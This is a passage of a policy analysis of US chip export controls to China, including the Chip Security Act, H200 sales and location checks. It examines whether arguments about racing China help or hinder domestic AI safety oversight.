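The AI Overwatch Act shows how far the demands had grown. In July its sponsors were preparing to shorten its ban on selling the most advanced chips to China from two years to 18 months, but by November they wanted to make it permanent.

It is hard to say how much of this change the scandal caused. Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, a few days after the first report. The Business Times points out that this gave Republican leaders a reason to settle the terms before January, when the new majority takes over. The White House had also begun helping to draft provisions.

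On 3 December the three bills were still proposals, and negotiators had not published the final defence bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65 per cent chance of passing, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*. He expected concessions on both sides. In the same article, Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said Trump would have to sign almost anything in a bill that funds the military.

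### When the White House would rather sell chips

The H200 decisions show how quickly a government can change its mind about what rivalry with China requires. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Huang, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the chip to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026, BIS had licensed nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

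The government also wanted a quarter of the proceeds. The New Republic's *Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Confirms Trump Put Our National Security for Sale* reports Gregory Meeks's account of closed testimony by Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter. Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that Trump and Huang negotiated a government share of the sales. Teter warned Nvidia that it could not lawfully just hand over profits, so officials used a 25 per cent tariff instead.

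The approvals led to few sales. In February an enforcement official told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). In August Nvidia described its revenue from Chinese data centres as near zero, and it has since said it halted H200 shipments to China. Meeks's account refers to H200s "shipped to China so far", so some may have been shipped later in the year. Meeks also said Teter knew of no checks by Nvidia on where those chips had gone.

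Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer in 2025 that location checks make sense as policy only while Washington wants to restrict China's access to chips. "That context may not exist for much longer," he said. If the government approves the sale of an H200 to a buyer in Shanghai, finding the chip there no longer reveals a violation. The export agency would then have no reason to check the chip's location, though a safety overseer would still want to know it.

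The best reply comes from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which argues that location checks also help a government that wants to sell chips, because it can approve more exports with less risk of diversion. This works for sales to Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates, where diversion is still a concern, but it hardly applies to chips that Washington has agreed to sell to China.

Congress has so far acted differently from the White House. Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025 as the administration moved to approve H200 sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). His committee approved the Chip Security Act three months later. Winter-Levy's warning has proved partly right about the president but, for now, wrong about Congress. However, Congress can't operate landmark servers or inspect data centres, and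 the officials who can do these things work for the president.

The argument from rivalry can be used both for and against selling chips to China. Huang wants to sell them for much the same reason that Cotton wants to stop him. Huang called American victory in AI "imperative" in his testimony, and he argues that restrictions give Huawei a protected home market in which to improve its chips. People who support location checks as a way to win would have to drop them if they came to think selling chips was a better way.

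### Assurances that could limit an overseer

To win votes, supporters have described the Chip Security Act as a modest measure. The Foundation for American Innovation says the act has nothing to do with GPS tracking, geofencing or kill switches. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund stresses that companies would prove where their chips are, without government surveillance or a required technology. Dorsey says companies would have to detect and report possible diversion but keep control of their proprietary information.

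A safety overseer would eventually need records in government hands, and perhaps training code and the power to stop a training run, all of which these promises rule out. If supporters then asked for these things, opponents could quote the promises against them.

CSIS makes the strongest case that the United States would lose customers after such a reversal. It cites the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device designed to give American authorities access to the keys. Foreign companies responded by advertising products without such access. The comparison to the present bill is weak, because location checks collect far less than the Clipper chip would have exposed. It would fit much better if Congress promised a simple location check and later turned it into remote control.

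Supporters can reply that a promise about one bill doesn't bind a later Congress. Foster's plan for operating licences shows that a modest first law need not be the last. But critics can also cite the plan as evidence for their case, because he announced it before the Chip Security Act had passed. He would have been easier to trust if the sponsors had said from the start which further powers they wanted and which they would refuse.

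### How talk of a race can speed things up

Anyone who believes the United States must win an AI race has a reason to oppose whatever slows American developers. Tim Scott, the Republican who chaired the December hearing, put the argument bluntly: "Sitting this race out is not an option." He was arguing for tighter chip controls, but others could use the same argument just as well to oppose a pause in training, compulsory tests before a large run, or the inspection of the Texas data centre.

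The argument was also used elsewhere on the day he spoke. WHDH's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects* reported that Trump signed a law to speed up permits for energy and infrastructure projects and presented it as a way to compete with China. His administration said the law would allow more data centres. Rivalry was therefore used to justify faster building, but this doesn't prove that it got the law passed, because the law also had support for reasons unrelated to China, such as energy costs and construction jobs.

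Warren gave the best reply at the same hearing, promising to fight for limits on "unlimited development of artificial intelligence" while also calling for stricter chip controls. A legislator can want both fewer chips for China and more caution from American companies. Restricting China's chips may make that caution easier to accept, since a country with a secure lead loses less by waiting.

There are signs of a separate constituency for safety. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. In November, House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members. Its members want to be able to advise Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for the government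 to have the power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. But even the caucus says it wants to reduce the dangers without giving up American leadership.

### What evidence would settle the argument

The votes, licences and sales decisions are on record, but two larger claims about the China argument are conjecture. Some supporters may think that using it had no political downside, because Congress would never have paid for location checks on safety grounds. Critics may think that every speech about a race with China makes a domestic safety law harder to pass. Neither claim follows from the vote counts, because nobody knows how the same Congress would have voted after a different campaign.

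Legislators in California, New York and Illinois passed AI safety laws for American developers without the promise of stopping smugglers. But these laws mostly require reporting and planning, and the states have Democratic majorities, so their passage doesn't show that a divided Congress would have built a system for tracking chips without that promise.

A vote on extending the June amendment's chip registry to large data centres inside the United States would be more informative, provided the proposal listed loss of control among its purposes. If most supporters of the export version accepted the change, the China argument would have helped build support for oversight. If they voted it down and said it would help China win, the critics would have strong evidence, though a defeat over cost or privacy would show less.

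Researchers could also test the wording before anyone votes. They could randomly split 3,000 people into three equal groups and give each group a different case for chip checks, based on rivalry with China, loss of control, or both. They could then ask every group about location checks abroad and compulsory safety tests at home. With 1,000 people per group, a difference of five percentage points would usually be too large to explain by chance. If the rivalry version raised support for checks abroad but lowered it for tests at home, the two aims would conflict, at least among the public. Congressional staff would be a better group to ask, though far fewer of them would answer.

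Researchers will get some evidence from the new Congress without running an experiment. If the FRONTIER Act comes to a vote, they can compare its supporters with those of the chip bills and examine opponents' reasons. They can also watch what happens the next time a president offers to sell China a better chip. That offer would give legislators less reason to fund location checks if they want them only to enforce a ban, but more reason if they want to know where dangerous AI is being developed.
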